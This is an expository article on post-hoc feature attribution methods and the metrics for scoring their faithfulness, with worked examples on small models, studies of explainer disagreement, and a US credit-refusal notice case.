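# Comparing post-hoc explanation methods by numbers, and testing the metrics

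## What explanation methods produce and why they are hard to score

Post-hoc explanation methods report which parts of an input drove a trained machine-learning model's output. A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network might use one to find out why the network turned down a particular applicant. A biologist might use one to see which genes a model relies on when it predicts how a tumour responds to a drug. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often give different answers for the same prediction, so anyone choosing one needs a way to score them.

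A *model* is a function f that turns an input x, a list of features such as age and income, into an output such as a probability of default. An *explainer* is a procedure that takes the model and an input and returns an explanation. Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, distinguish *feature attributions*, which give each feature a real-valued importance score, from *feature selections*, or rationales, which only mark each feature as important or not. The features in the explanation need not be the raw inputs. Explainers for images, for example, often score patches of neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels.

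Explanations also differ in reach. A *local* explanation concerns one input, and a *global* explanation is the same for every input in the dataset.

### Six explainers on one small model

The model f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two features. If feature 1 is larger in half of the inputs and feature 2 in the other half, the model returns feature 1 for the first group and feature 2 for the second. Explainers disagree even on this example, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

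The *input gradient* is the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature at x. Its scores are in units of output per unit of feature, so measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its score by a thousand. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients at many copies of x with Gaussian noise added. Its scores have the same units, and the user sets the standard deviation σ of the noise.

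*Integrated Gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (all zeros, for instance). The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

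The scores are in units of model output and add up to f(x) − f(x′).

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. In its common linear form, LIME switches features on and off at random, records the original model's output each time, and fits a linear regression that gives more weight to the versions closest to the original input. The regression coefficients are the scores. With on/off features, the scores are in units of the original model's output, but they don't have to add up exactly to the prediction.

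*SHAP* requires its scores to add up to the difference between f(x) and the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The scores are again in units of output.

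*SAGE* applies the same averaging to the model's error over a whole dataset. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) measures how much the loss falls, compared with always predicting the mean, as the model gains access to more features. SAGE therefore returns a global explanation, a single list of scores in units of loss.

For the input (4, 1), with zeros wherever a method needs a stand-in for an absent feature, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

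| Explainer | Unit | Scores for features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | output per unit of feature | (1, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | output per unit of feature | (0.98, 0.02) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 10 | output per unit of feature | (0.58, 0.42) |
| Integrated Gradients | output | (4, 0) |
| LIME, halving the weight for each feature switched off | output | (3.33, 0.33) |
| SHAP | output | (3.5, 0.5) |
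| SAGE, if the two groups mirror each other | loss | two equal scores |

SmoothGrad drifts towards an even split because wide noise moves many of the copies into the second group. The LIME coefficients and the regression's intercept of 0.44 add up to 4.11, while the model's output is 4.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both start from zeros and divide the same total of 4 between the two features, but they divide it differently, and neither is wrong. Integrated Gradients moves both features together, so feature 2 never exceeds feature 1 and gets no credit. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Feature 2 gets 1 when it is added first, because it raises the output from 0 to 1 by itself, and 0 when it is added second, so its average is 0.5.

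### One answer for everybody, or one for each input

If the scores are normalized to sum to one, a local explainer such as the input gradient returns (1, 0) for every input in the first group and (0, 1) for every input in the second. A global explainer returns (0.5, 0.5) for all of them, and it is not obvious which explainer is better.

The local explanation is the useful one for somebody in the second group who wants to raise their own output. If they acted on (0.5, 0.5), they would put half of their effort into feature 1, which has no effect on their output. But (0.5, 0.5) is the right summary for an organisation deciding which features to keep collecting. If it relied on a single local explanation of (1, 0), it could drop feature 2 and spoil the predictions for half of its data.

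The local explanations contain more information than the global one. Averaging them over the dataset gives (0.5, 0.5), but you can't recover them from that average. A different model, f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, has a gradient of (0.5, 0.5) at every input, so it has the same global explanation as the two-group model. But someone has to read a thousand local explanations instead of one global explanation. Hill and colleagues take this into account by preferring the more global of two explainers that reflect the model equally well, much as a statistician prefers the simpler of two equally accurate models.

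Their own experiments include a dataset close to the two-group example, with two clusters of points and a different relevant feature in each. Integrated Gradients picked out the relevant feature most often, and SAGE did badly. The scoring rule made that result likely, because it scored methods on whether they identified the one relevant feature of each input. SAGE gives the same answer for every input, so it can be right for only one of two equal-sized clusters.

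### Model truth and data truth

A classifier is easy to score because the test set comes with labels. Explanations come with no such answer key, and the size and opacity of modern models is only part of the reason. In the two-group example the whole formula is in plain view, and it still does not settle whether feature 2 deserves 0 or 0.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace differences of this kind to choices that each method makes out of the user's sight:

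- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference the method compares the input with
- along which path it moves from one to the other
- which neighbourhood counts as local
- for methods that pass credit backwards through a network's layers, what quantity has to stay constant on the way

They conclude that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question. I think an explanation can still be wrong, though. An explainer has failed by any standard if it assigns importance to a feature that the model ignores and that is unrelated to anything else in the data.

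Explanations are harder to score when the model ignores a feature that is informative about the label. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a correct explanation can then mean two things. *Model truth* is the set of features the model uses, and *data truth* is the set of features that carry information about the label. The sets can also differ in the other direction, because a model may use a feature that has no relation to the label (a suppressor variable).

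SHAP has a version for each. The *interventional* version fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, while the *observational* version uses values that tend to occur with the known ones. Suppose the model is f(x) = x₁, and feature 2, which the model does not use, has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1 (both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1). At the input (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives (1, 0). Observational SHAP gives (0.6, 0.4), because knowing only that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8.

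The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. Interventional SHAP assigned it no importance, while observational SHAP assigned it some. The observational result could be a nuisance, or it could be what an auditor wants if the worry is that a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates.

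Chen and colleagues then tried both versions on two practical tasks. In the first, they reset the top-ranked features of hypothetical loan applicants to the average, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is the change that comes from resetting it to the average. The second task is better evidence that the right version depends on the purpose. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a sparse regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit with genes that the model had discarded.

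Learning what is true of the data is also difficult because an explainer has access to only one model. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictive behaviour could receive substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but disagreed between types. If two models predict equally well but yield different lists of important features, at least one list is an incomplete account of the data, even if both describe their models perfectly.

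Researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they score explanations by their properties. *Faithfulness* metrics test whether an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, typically by altering the features it ranks highest and observing how the output changes. *Robustness* metrics test whether the explanation stays stable under disturbances such as a small change to the input. *Complexity* metrics measure how simple explanations are, either individually or, as with globalness, across a dataset. The remaining metrics measure *agreement with the known answer*, using data or models built so that the experimenter knows the relevant features in advance.

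### How often explainers disagree

The best-known measurement of disagreement between explainers comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 21 had often seen explainers disagree about the same prediction, and 24 said the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, so they compare the top features, their order and their signs.

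Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into metrics. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only those in the same position. If one explainer's top three features are, in order, age, prior offences and length of stay, and another's are prior offences, age and sex, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

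They then ran six explainers on four datasets, including COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on some of the inputs, meaning that the two explainers ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, but they computed it for the top five of the seven features, and two lists drawn at random would agree at about 0.71 on average.

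For news articles averaging 44 words, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Shuffled lists would score about 0.02, so the explainers were only a little better than chance at putting the same word in the same place.

On COMPAS, input gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures output per unit of feature and the second measures output, so a fair part of the disagreement is probably because they measure different quantities.

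Agreement between methods varied most on images. The rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also uses regression, was 0.90 over super-pixels, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image regions matters. It may, but the two pairs also used different methods, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of region size from the effect of method.

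These figures are from 2022 and describe fairly small models. Disagreement between explanation methods was similar or stronger for the neural network compared with logistic regression, and stronger for text than for tables, so the results give no reason to expect the methods to agree more on larger models.

Even close agreement would not show that the explainers are right, because they could share a bias. In the image experiments in *Feature salience* (2026), the importance that nearly all the attribution methods gave a feature broadly depended more on how much it stood out visually than on how useful it was for the task.

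When explanations conflict, practitioners mostly choose between them by the reputation of the method. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, a different group that included academics. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and about a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date rather than the explanation itself. The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement, but it comes from only 14 people who had faced such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule for picking a method, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

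## Scoring whether an explanation matches the model

Faithfulness metrics treat an explanation as a prediction about the model. For example, if an explainer gives age a high score, changing an applicant's age should change the model's output. The metrics differ in which features the evaluator alters, what the evaluator substitutes for the original values (the *replacement value*), and which changes in output count in the explanation's favour.

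Let s(x) be the output being explained, usually the probability of the model's predicted class. The class stays fixed while the evaluator changes the input, even if the model then predicts a different one.

### Checking the size of the scores

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced *infidelity*, the average squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

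infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of scores, in output per unit of feature, and I is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The product φ · I is the sum of each score times the change in its feature. Lower infidelity is better, and an explanation that predicts every change in output exactly gets 0. Infidelity is in squared units of output, so figures from different models need normalizing before comparison.

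The evaluator has to choose the distribution of I, and that choice can decide which explainer scores better. Take the model f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) again, at the input (4, 1) and with zeros as replacement values. Integrated Gradients returned (4, 0), in units of output, which implies that removing feature 1 lowers the output by 4. The output actually falls by 3, because the model then returns the value of feature 2. *Occlusion*, an explainer that removes each feature by itself and uses the fall in output as the score, returns (3, 0), so it is correct for single features by construction. But removing both features lowers the output by 4. The Integrated Gradients scores add up to that amount, while the Occlusion scores add up to only 3.

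| Explanation | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing both together |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (4, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP (3.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Occlusion (3, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The explanation with the lowest infidelity is the input gradient if the changes are tiny steps in one feature, occlusion if each change sets one feature to zero, and the Shapley value under a particular weighting of all the subsets of features. So when SHAP scores best on infidelity, the reason may only be that the evaluator removed features the same way SHAP does.

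Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared gap:

faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of φᵢ over S, s(x) − s(x without S) )

S ranges over subsets of features of one fixed size, and "x without S" is the input with those features set to their replacement values. The scores here are in units of the output. Higher values are better, and the maximum is 1.

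This is a weaker test, because a correlation ignores scale and offset. Suppose that removing each of three features by itself lowers the output by 3, 1 and 0. The scores (3, 1, 0), (30, 10, 0) and (103, 101, 100) all get a perfect correlation of 1, though a reader would conclude from the last list that the three features matter about equally. Twenty features have 15,504 subsets of size five, so Bhatt and colleagues estimate the correlation from a random sample of subsets, and they warn that the result may be inaccurate. They also leave the replacement value open. It could be the mean of the training data, an input for which the output is close to zero, or a value that a generative model produces.

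### Checking which features come first

Other metrics ignore the sizes of the scores and test only which features the explanation selects or ranks highest. For text, the usual pair comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets on which people had marked the passages that support each label. If R is the set of words in the rationale, then:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

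sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the important words should lower the model's confidence. Lower sufficiency is better, because the model's confidence should not fall when only those words remain. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a low score means the words are sufficient.

An attribution has to be converted into a rationale before either formula applies. DeYoung and colleagues take the top k words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. To avoid depending on one k, they also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

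They report the same figures for randomly ordered words, without which the results are hard to interpret. On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for the random order, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. On articles about clinical trials, where the model predicted poorly, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006, against −0.001 for the random order.

Image researchers more often use *deletion* and *insertion* curves, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed together with an explainer of that name. For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels in order of importance and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good explanation gives a sharp drop, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the evaluator starts from an image without detail and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.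 *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) writes insertion as an average over S steps, and deletion has the same form:

deletion = (1/S) × Σₖ s(x without the top k pixels)

insertion = (1/S) × Σₖ s(the top k pixels alone)

For max(x₁, x₂) at (4, 1), removing feature 1 and then feature 2 leaves outputs of 1 and 0, so the deletion score, their mean, is 0.5. Removing feature 2 first leaves 4 and 0, for a score of 2. The insertion score is 4 when feature 1 is added first and 2.5 when feature 2 is. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion all rank feature 1 first, so they get the same deletion and insertion scores, although their infidelity scores differed.

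The two curves also favour different kinds of explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion gives better scores to maps that sharply pick out a small region, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out maps, because these add relevant secondary detail. The paper's own explainer did best on deletion, and RISE did best on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because its first altered images are still close to the real one, whereas insertion starts from an image that is nothing like it.

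### Inputs the model has never seen

Every metric so far runs the model on inputs with parts missing, and most models were not trained on such inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of restoring an oval region onto a plain grey canvas. The classifier may give "balloon" a high probability because the picture now looks like a printed balloon. This change in output does not reflect the importance of the pixels.

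Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on images with 90% of their pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and the original model failed largely because they were unlike the ones it was trained on. The gap between the two models' accuracies doesn't measure this effect exactly, because the new model could also learn to rely on different pixels.

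Researchers call this the *out-of-distribution* problem, and it affects comparisons between explainers as well as the absolute scores. An explainer can score well on deletion by ranking first the pixels that most disrupt the model's predictions when they turn grey. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that altered inputs should stay within the range of the training data, partly because of what people take an explanation to mean.

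### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed to retrain the model after each removal, and named the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Run the explainer on every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training set, five times over, and average their accuracy on the altered test set.
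4. Compare the result with a random ranking and with a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the model at all.

A steeper fall in accuracy means a better explanation. By this test, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) were no better than random rankings on three large image datasets. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single estimate. The only methods that clearly beat random rankings were averaging the squares of noisy gradients and taking their variance. The test takes a lot of compute, because 18 explainers, three datasets, five levels of removal and five repeats require 1,350 training runs.

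Retraining also means that the evaluator no longer tests the model that the explainer explained. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about any particular model. Retraining thus moves the test from model truth towards data truth. Suppose two features are exact copies and the model uses only the first. A perfect explanation marks the first feature. When the evaluator removes that feature and retrains, the new model uses the copy and accuracy doesn't change, so the perfect explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and suggest measuring at many levels of removal to find the point where the last copy disappears.

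The ROAR paper's own demonstration illustrates well how retraining changes the question, though the paper interprets the result differently. The
demonstration used generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features were removed. The paper concludes that ROAR caught a bad ranking that the test without retraining missed.

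The formula for the data suggests another explanation. Each input is x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, where the label depends only on the sign of z, and the noise η affects all 16 features at about ten times the strength of the signal. A least-squares model predicts better if it uses the uninformative features, known as suppressor variables, to estimate η and subtract it. Removing them breaks the original model, so the rapid fall in accuracy at least partly reflected that model's dependence on them. After retraining, accuracy recovers because the four informative features can be combined to cancel the noise. ROAR's result is therefore correct about which features are informative in the data, but it wrongly implies that the original model didn't rely on the others.

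ROAR has another weakness, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues call class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). If an explainer marks exactly the pixels that make up a bird, removing them leaves a grey bird-shaped patch that a retrained model can learn to recognise. Rong and colleagues found that the shape of the removed region, rather than the pixel values in it, strongly affected the results.

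Smooth maps also seem to have an advantage. On a dataset of small images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing the pixels selected by Integrated Gradients or two similar explainers did not lower accuracy after retraining until 70% of the pixels were gone. Explainers with smooth maps did best, and the paper's own method caught up with them once its map was smoothed.

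### Repairs that keep the original model

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus a little noise. The filled region no longer stands out, so its shape carries little information, and the picture stays closer to the images the model was trained on. ROAD tests the original model without retraining it, which cuts computation by up to 99%. Evaluators remove either the most relevant pixels first, where a faster fall in accuracy is better, or the least relevant first, where a slower fall is better.

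*H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD instead of insertion and deletion because they introduce artefacts, and instead of ROAR because retraining takes a lot of computation. ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, which relies on nearby pixels being alike, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. In tabular data, for example, it cannot fill in a missing income from the applicant's age. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAD is still biased towards blurry maps. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which uses ROAD on satellite images of burnt land, describes it as reducing some artefacts but not removing every effect of unfamiliar inputs.

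Blurring is an older fix. Petsiuk and colleagues use it for insertion because a blurred canvas has no sharp edges to mislead the classifier. They don't use it for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, in which case blurring removes very little. Yeh and colleagues raise the same objection to removing scattered single pixels, so they remove whole squares instead.

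For tables, the evaluator can choose replacement values that fit the remaining features, as observational SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey note that this requires estimating how every feature depends on every combination of the others, which is hard when there are many features. A realistic replacement also restores some of the information the evaluator removed. In the earlier example of f(x) = x₁ at the input (1, 1), setting feature 1 to its mean lowers the output by 1, but replacing it with its expected value given the correlated feature 2 lowers it by only 0.2.

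The most thorough fix is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore masked words. This training gives the model a representation of "no information at this position", so an evaluator can mask a word without producing an unfamiliar kind of input. However, this approach requires training a special model, so it does not help an auditor who must evaluate a model someone else has already built.

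### Three choices behind every metric

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that metrics of this kind share a structure. An evaluator makes three choices:

- *Comparisons*: which altered inputs to set beside the original, and with what probabilities.
- *An assessment rule*: what counts in the explanation's favour at each comparison.
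- *An aggregation rule*: how to combine the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them.

The faithfulness of an explanation e is A[ℓ(ω; s)], where ω is a comparison drawn from the chosen distribution, ℓ is the assessment rule and A is the aggregation rule. For infidelity, a comparison is a random change I to the input, the assessment is the negative squared difference between the predicted and actual change in the output, and the aggregation is the mean. The minus sign makes higher values better.

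Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight metrics in this form and check that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They sort the metrics into three groups. *Correspondence* metrics test whether the scores predict or track changes in the output. *Dependence* metrics test whether disturbing the important features changes the output. *Retained support* metrics test whether the important features are enough to maintain the output by themselves, or whether disturbing the other features leaves it unchanged.

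| Group | Metric | Altered inputs | Counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | random changes | a small squared gap between predicted and actual change | mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | random subsets replaced | larger falls where the scores add up to more | correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | a large fall | mean |
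| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | top-ranked features replaced, step by step | a large fall | mean |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | noise added to top-ranked features | a large change in either direction | mean |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | a high output | mean |
| Retained support | Insertion | top-ranked features restored, step by step | a high output | mean |
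| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to the other features | a small change in either direction | mean |

Deletion belongs with the dependence metrics because a small area under its curve is the same as a large average fall from s(x). ROAR does not fit this structure because it retrains the model as well as changing the input.

### When two metrics rank explanations in opposite orders

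Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a review says "good, not boring", and a classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive. The features are the words "not" (feature 1), "good" (feature 2) and "boring" (feature 3). One explanation selects "not" and another selects "good".

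| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with nothing else | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "good" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves "good, boring", but "good" is better by sufficiency, because "not" by itself is no evidence of a positive review. Both results describe the classifier correctly.

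The comprehensiveness of a set of words is the sufficiency score of all the other words. The odd rationale "good, boring" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.7, higher than that of either word alone, because removing both leaves only "not". So a high comprehensiveness doesn't show that the selected words, taken together, favour the prediction.

The reversal can happen even without a word like "boring" that lowers the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness together, using a model with four on/off features whose output never falls when a feature is added. They give three explanations of one output, and each metric ranks a different one first.

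The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. DeYoung and colleagues' published results give some idea. The input gradient had higher comprehensiveness than attention weights (the weights a language model places on each word) on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five of them, so the two metrics ranked the methods in opposite orders on those five. Most of these differences were small. LIME beat both methods on both metrics on six of the seven datasets.

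### Incomplete definitions and poor measurements

If metrics disagree, one natural conclusion is that some of them are bad instruments, like thermometers that give different readings in the same room. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a different diagnosis. They distinguish three possible sources of disagreement:

- People may hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is.
- They may share one idea that is incomplete, and complete it in different ways.
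- They may agree on exactly what to measure, and measure it with different errors.

They think the second source best explains the differences between the eight metrics. All eight judge an explanation by comparing the model's output at altered inputs with what the explanation implies about that output. But an explanation can be interpreted in more than one way. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on these features, or that these features are enough to produce it. An attribution could be a prediction about the size of each change, or only a ranking. An evaluator has to choose an interpretation before checking whether it is accurate, and the general demand for accuracy doesn't determine which one to choose.

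The review example supports them. The metrics disagree even though the example has no sampling error and the outputs are known exactly, so more precise measurement would give the same four numbers. Which word the prediction depends on and which word is enough by itself are different questions about this classifier.

Their argument against the third source is less convincing as a general claim. They observe that each rebuilt metric reproduces its original exactly, and conclude that the metrics must differ in the quantity they define rather than in how well they compute it. But bad metrics can be reconstructed exactly too. If the sign of comprehensiveness is reversed, the best explanation is the one that names the features whose removal matters least, and this metric still meets all four of their conditions for a valid specification. Writing a metric in the three-part form shows what it computes,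 but it takes a separate argument to show that the quantity is worth measuring.

Some disagreement looks like measurement error. With the grey oval that resembles a balloon, the evaluator wanted to measure the effect of removing the information in those pixels but instead measured the model's reaction to a shape. If poor removal causes part of the disagreement, better removal should reduce it, and Rong and colleagues report that evaluation strategies became more consistent after they removed the influence of the mask's shape. In a recent example, *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* scored nine explainers with ROAD, removing the most relevant features first to test dependence and the least relevant first to test retained support. The two rankings were identical, though partly by luck, since several neighbours in the ranking differed by less than the reported variability.

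Shanklin and colleagues allow for this. They count different approximations of an agreed set of comparisons as measurement error, and accept that differences in the choice of replacement value may or may not count as such. A useful test is whether two metrics would still disagree if the evaluator could remove information perfectly and draw unlimited samples. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would still disagree, so the evaluator has to choose between them by purpose. Two versions of deletion that differ only in the shade of grey probably would not, so the evaluator should look for the better measurement.

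### Explaining a refusal of credit

Shanklin and colleagues use American credit law to show how a purpose can narrow the choice. A US lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule requires the notice to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored and to leave out no principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or use a particular method to choose the reasons. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

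Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such notices in 2022. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant. It then uses the Shapley rule to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. The procedure therefore contains a faithfulness metric, and the choices made in it need to be justified, as with any other metric.

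One of these choices is the approved profile, which supplies the replacement values. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Both purposes favour a profile that only just qualifies. One example in the official interpretation also supports such a profile, because it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The interpretation doesn't require this, since its other example uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a borderline profile, but its illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

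The setting is less helpful when factors act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of existing credit. Together these raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

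Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different answers here too, if "removing" a factor means setting it to its value in the approved profile.

| Reasons named in the notice | Total Shapley share | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments, credit use | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

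Sufficiency selects the same notice as the Wells Fargo procedure. Comprehensiveness selects a notice listing missed payments and one of the two interacting factors, which is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to correct.

That does not make single corrections the right standard in general. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one would change nothing, so a ranking by single corrections would give both a score of zero, while the Shapley rule would give each of them 2. A lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to argue that a principal reason is a factor with a large share of the score difference, while one who uses comprehensiveness has to argue that it is a factor whose correction would help. The regulation allows both arguments.

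## Putting scores from different methods and models on one scale

A metric's raw scores are often not comparable across explanation methods and models. Explanation methods return importance scores in different units, some with signs and some without. Models differ in how much their output can change, so a metric score that is excellent for one model may be poor for another. The scores also depend on the metric's settings, such as the size of the patches it removes and the value it replaces them with.

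Changing the version of a metric can change a score substantially. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) scored RISE on the image classifier ResNet50 at 0.411 with ordinary deletion and 0.256 with a variant called Deletion+. Lower is better on both, but the explainer and the model were the same, so the difference comes from the metric and doesn't mean the explanations were better. On a second classifier, VGG16, the scores were 0.398 and 0.260. RISE therefore did better on VGG16 by ordinary deletion and on ResNet50 by Deletion+, although both gaps were smaller than the reported variability.

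### Rescaling the attributions

The simplest way to put explanations on one scale is to divide each explanation's scores by the sum of their absolute values. For max(x₁, x₂) at (4, 1), SHAP's scores of (3.5, 0.5) become (0.875, 0.125), and Integrated Gradients' scores of (4, 0) become (1, 0). This keeps the signs and the proportions between features but loses the total, so a reader can no longer tell whether the features moved the output by 4 or by 0.04. Dividing by the plain sum is risky when signs differ, because the sum can be close to zero. The scores (3, −2.9) add up to 0.1 and would become (30, −29).

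Normalizing scores doesn't convert their units. Suppose a credit model's output rises by 0.00001 for each dollar of income and by 0.01 for each year of age. Normalized gradients give age 99.9% of the importance. For an applicant who is 30,000 dollars and 10 years above the baseline, multiplying each gradient by that difference gives 0.3 for income and 0.1 for age, so income's share is 75%. An evaluator who wants to compare gradients with SHAP should multiply before normalizing, but the product measures a feature's contribution relative to the baseline instead of the output's sensitivity to that feature, so it counts as a different explainer.

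Converting scores to ranks keeps only the order of the features. Deletion, insertion and comprehensiveness use only that order, so any rescaling that preserves it leaves their results unchanged. Infidelity depends on the size of the scores, so normalizing them first can make a perfect explanation fail.

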